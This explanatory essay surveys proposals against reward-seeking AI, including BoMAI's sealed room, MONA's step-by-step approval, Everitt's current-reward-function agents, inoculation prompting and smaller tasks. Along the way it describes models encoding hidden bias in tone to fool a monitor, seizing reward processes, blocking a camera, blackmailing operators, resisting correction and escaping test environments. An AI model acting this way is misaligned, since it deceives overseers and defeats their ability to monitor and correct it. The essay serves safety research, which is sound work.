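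The model quickly learned to avoid the monitor's penalties, but its decisions still depended on nationality. In one case it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher doubtfully, so the tone carried the information the monitor was meant to detect. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist antibiotics. Their result supports the claim that penalties can produce concealment, but it doesn't show that they produce long-term goals, since the task had only two steps and the model didn't need such a goal to hide its bias.

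Penalties seem to work better when developers can reliably detect the offence. In Anthropic's November 2025 experiment, the model that researchers penalised for cheating did not develop the wider misbehaviour that appeared in the unpenalised model.

### Using the misbehaviour as a warning

Short-sighted models may misbehave where people can see it, because they can't wait for a better moment and don't care what people find out after the episode. Mallen thinks developers could use this as evidence for a pause, or for slower and more expensive ways of training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 gave people visible evidence of misbehavior.

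He also gives reasons why a warning might not be enough. The misbehaviour may get worse so gradually that people become used to it. It can look like an obedient model trying too hard. Developers might also know that something is wrong but not whether they have an episode-reward seeker or a schemer pretending to be one. If they are in a hurry, they may train the behaviour away and carry on, and then Cotra's prediction becomes relevant again.

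Whether developers get a warning before a model seizes control of its reward process depends partly on the tasks they give it. A model that is doing well at its task will attempt a seizure only if it thinks it is likely to succeed, so if it judges its chances well, its first attempt will probably work. A model that expects to fail its task may try with only a one-in-ten chance, and nine in ten such attempts will fail. Developers who want to see an attempt early could therefore give models nearly hopeless tasks in a setting where a successful attempt would do little harm.

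It is also uncertain whether correction makes models more patient, but researchers could test this. They could correct copies of one model different numbers of times, then offer each copy a choice between a better score now and a better chance of staying in use. If the copies corrected more times chose the better score less often, that would be evidence for the ratchet. Højmark and colleagues' tests of o3 did not include such a choice.

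Mallen points out that if developers withdraw every model that admits in an honest test that it would misbehave, they will tend to keep models that didn't believe the test or that wanted to stay in use. Stopping to change the training method would avoid some of this selection, but testing small changes until one passes would strengthen it.

### Sealing the episode

Developers could also let the AI want reward but make power useless for getting it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which is designed to seek only the current episode's reward.

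BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all remaining steps earn 0. BoMAI might persuade the operator to leave and seize power for it, but by then its rewards for the episode would already be settled.

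BoMAI learns partly by letting a human mentor choose the actions for whole episodes. It does this more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor, and the chance of this falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The room protects people only if BoMAI learns from experience that influencing the outside world is useless to it. BoMAI considers many hypotheses about where its reward comes from, including that it is the number the operator types and that it is the number stored in the computer's memory. The stored number might still change if BoMAI tricked the operator into starting some process after leaving the room. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Cohen's later work describes the same difficulty using a box and a camera.

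BoMAI's designers deal with it by making the agent favour hypotheses that use little memory. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get. The program can use unlimited memory between episodes but only a fixed number of cells, written ℓ, during one. Before BoMAI has any evidence, it gives each program a weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. A program that predicts how events outside the room affect this episode's reward has to keep track of the outside world while the episode is running, which should take extra cells. Suppose it takes ten more. With β at 0.5, the program starts out about a thousand times less likely than one that treats the outside world as frozen. With β at 0.1, it starts out ten billion times less likely.

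Cohen and colleagues call a hypothesis benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that the agent's actions cause during that episode. Their safety theorem is

lim(β→0) P[ from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign hypothesis ] = 1

By choosing a small enough β, the designers can make it as likely as they like that BoMAI will eventually and permanently lose interest in the outside world.

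The proof assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include a correct description of the world. BoMAI would therefore have to simulate the whole world many times over, so nobody could build it. The proof also assumes that nobody tampers with the computer, that the room doesn't leak, and that any accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

That last assumption is the least obvious, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, the 2021 version of the work, presents a rough check of it as preliminary evidence. For each of ten simple control problems from a public leaderboard, it compares the problem's size with that of the smallest neural network that did better than average. A problem with two variables needed a layer 20 units wide, and one with 24 variables needed 1,600. The trend is uneven, since another with 24 variables needed only 400.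 The check also compares unrelated problems, while the theorem needs a comparison between modelling a room and modelling the same room plus its surroundings.

The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. BoMAI might still give answers that are convincing but wrong. They regard this as a problem people can work on by trial and error, since a wrong answer from an unambitious agent isn't a catastrophe.

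The theorem assumes that every accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. This assumption fails for an agent connected to the internet. Composer, for example, can search the web and run commands, and part of its reward comes from how customers respond, so its reward can depend on outside events that it causes during the episode. The true hypothesis is then not benign itself, and it can't need more memory than itself. The result therefore doesn't apply to this kind of agent, however small β is.

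A test environment without internet access is closer to BoMAI's room, but the agents of July 2026 got out of one. Even if an environment doesn't leak, scores often wait on another machine before the training software uses them, so the reward isn't always final before the door opens. Developers could copy this part of BoMAI's design with fairly little effort by finalizing the score before anything the model wrote leaves the environment. They can't easily give up internet access, because customers pay for agents that act on their servers and send their e-mails. An isolated environment is better suited to a model that proves theorems or answers questions.

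### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues shorten the episode instead of sealing it. Their method is called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. Instead of crediting a step with its whole return, MONA credits it only with the reward for that step, which is the same as setting γ to 0 in the formula for return. To keep the model from ignoring the rest of the task, an overseer adds a second reward for how useful the step seems likely to be later:

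reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

The overseer has to predict how useful the step will be before seeing its result. If the overseer waited, the model could again earn reward by influencing the result.

MONA would reduce the episode to one step for an AI that seeks episode reward. Most ways of seizing a reward process need preparation, such as finding a password that is useful only later. Under ordinary training, a successful seizure also reinforces the step that found the password. Under MONA, that step earns reward only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer is unlikely to approve of a step that is useful only for taking over the scorer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at any step, an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control the situation and rewards of that step, but not those of later steps. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them.

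The researchers tested MONA in three settings, including the loan applications. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in whether a step got credit for later rewards. On the loans, the model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers changed the nationality on an application.

In a second setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

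The third setting was a grid in which an agent could push blocks into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when one block went in. Ordinary training produced an agent that pushed one block in front of the camera and then scored twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as the researchers intended. Of the three settings, this one is the closest to reward tampering, but it is also the simplest, and the researchers designed all three so that multi-step cheating would appear.

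MONA can make a model less capable, because the model learns only those plans whose value an overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that in 2016 played a move top players first took for a blunder. An overseer wouldn't have approved of that move, so MONA would probably not have taught it. For today's systems, Farquhar and colleagues suggest closer monitoring instead of MONA. MONA would mainly be useful for more capable systems whose plans people can't judge.

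It is hard to know how much capability this measure would take away from a working agent. The two tests with language models each had only two steps, while a research project might have thousands, and at each step the overseer would need to know roughly what the model has learned so far. The grid experiment gives a small indication of the problem. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look several steps ahead to perform well, but when it looked too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera. Between those points it did the task properly, but developers of a real system wouldn't know in advance where that range ended.

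Developers might try to improve approval by checking what happens next, but this can bring the problem back. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model. The model again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Approval based on a prediction market could have the same flaw. Traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a good score, and the overseer would approve of the step without knowing why.

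MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. For a capable agent, a single step could be a command that rewrites the scorer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps too short to contain an unacceptably dangerous action, but they acknowledge that superhuman systems could require very short steps. The model could also mislead the overseer about its current step.

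Finally, MONA removes an incentive from training but doesn't guarantee what the model will want. A model might already care about the whole task because of its earlier training or the text it learned from. If it never has to choose between approval now and approval later, MONA wouldn't train that goal away.

### Changing what the agent maximises

Farquhar and colleagues prove their result using causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and others developed to work out what an agent has a reason to control. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and colleagues apply these diagrams to an agent that can alter its own reward function. They propose, among other solutions, that the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even when a plan would change that function.

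Take the agent with the rocks and diamonds again, and suppose that its reward function pays 1 for each diamond it delivers and nothing for rocks. A simplified diagram of its situation has two routes from its action to its reward:

- action → objects delivered → reward
- action → reward function at scoring time → reward

An agent can have a reason to influence anything through which its actions affect what it maximises. The reward function is one such thing, so this agent can have a reason to edit it. Under the proposal, the agent uses its present reward function to score the objects delivered. Editing the function can still change the stored reward, but it no longer changes what the agent maximises, so the agent loses this reason to edit it.

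Suppose the agent has time to deliver one diamond, or to edit the function so that rocks pay 1 and then deliver three rocks.

| Plan | Judged by the function at scoring time | Judged by the present function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the function, then deliver three rocks | 3 | 0 |

The ordinary agent edits the function, and the other one delivers the diamond.

However, this agent may have a new reason to resist people. Suppose the developers realise that they want rocks after all and plan to correct the function halfway through the task. If the agent expects to follow the new function afterwards, it can predict that it will deliver fewer diamonds. That is a loss under its present function, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its function will never change. It has no reason to block the correction,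 but it may waste effort on plans that it will later abandon. An agent that cares only about this episode has a reason to resist only until the episode ends.

The agent could also leave the reward function alone but feed it false information, as it did in the grid when it blocked the camera's view. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about what happened, since covering a camera doesn't change what the agent believes is there. To do this, developers would have to find the agent's beliefs about blocks or diamonds in its internal workings and be sure they had found the right ones.

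Cohen and colleagues also warn that a diagram of an agent's situation helps designers only if it matches the agent's own model of that situation. Their diagram of BoMAI's room looked safe, but it assumed that the reward was the number the operator typed, and the agent might come to believe that the reward was the number in memory.

All these proposals also assume that developers decide what the agent maximises. They can write an objective into a planning program, but not into a language model.

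Mallen describes less direct ways to influence a trained model's motives. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that it may exploit flaws in the scoring. A model that exploits them is then following instructions, so training doesn't have to teach it disobedience. Mallen and his colleague Anders Woodruff also propose giving a model a mild wish for high scores that developers can easily satisfy, in the hope that training will strengthen this wish instead of a more dangerous one. Mallen thinks both ideas are promising, but he worries that inoculation prompting could lead a model to think about protecting its goals from training, which might make it a schemer. The mild wish for high scores might make reward hacking more frequent.

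### Smaller tasks and agreements

Developers can also give each copy less to do. Mallen suggests splitting a broad assignment, such as advancing the company's AI research, into many narrow ones, each with its own small budget and score. A copy with a small task has less to gain from an ambitious plan, and less time for one. But the copies would cooperate less well on the larger project, and companies might not accept this until they had seen serious misbehaviour. Small tasks also don't help much if the model believes its score depends on the whole project.

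Developers could also offer a model a high score for as long as it appears to behave, which would leave it little to gain by seizing control. The offer works only if the model believes it. Mallen advises developers to describe rewards honestly, because a model that learns from its work would probably find out that they had lied and stop trusting them. Guaranteed reward might also make the model less useful, since it would no longer need to do good work to get it. He expects such agreements to prolong models' cooperation, but not indefinitely.
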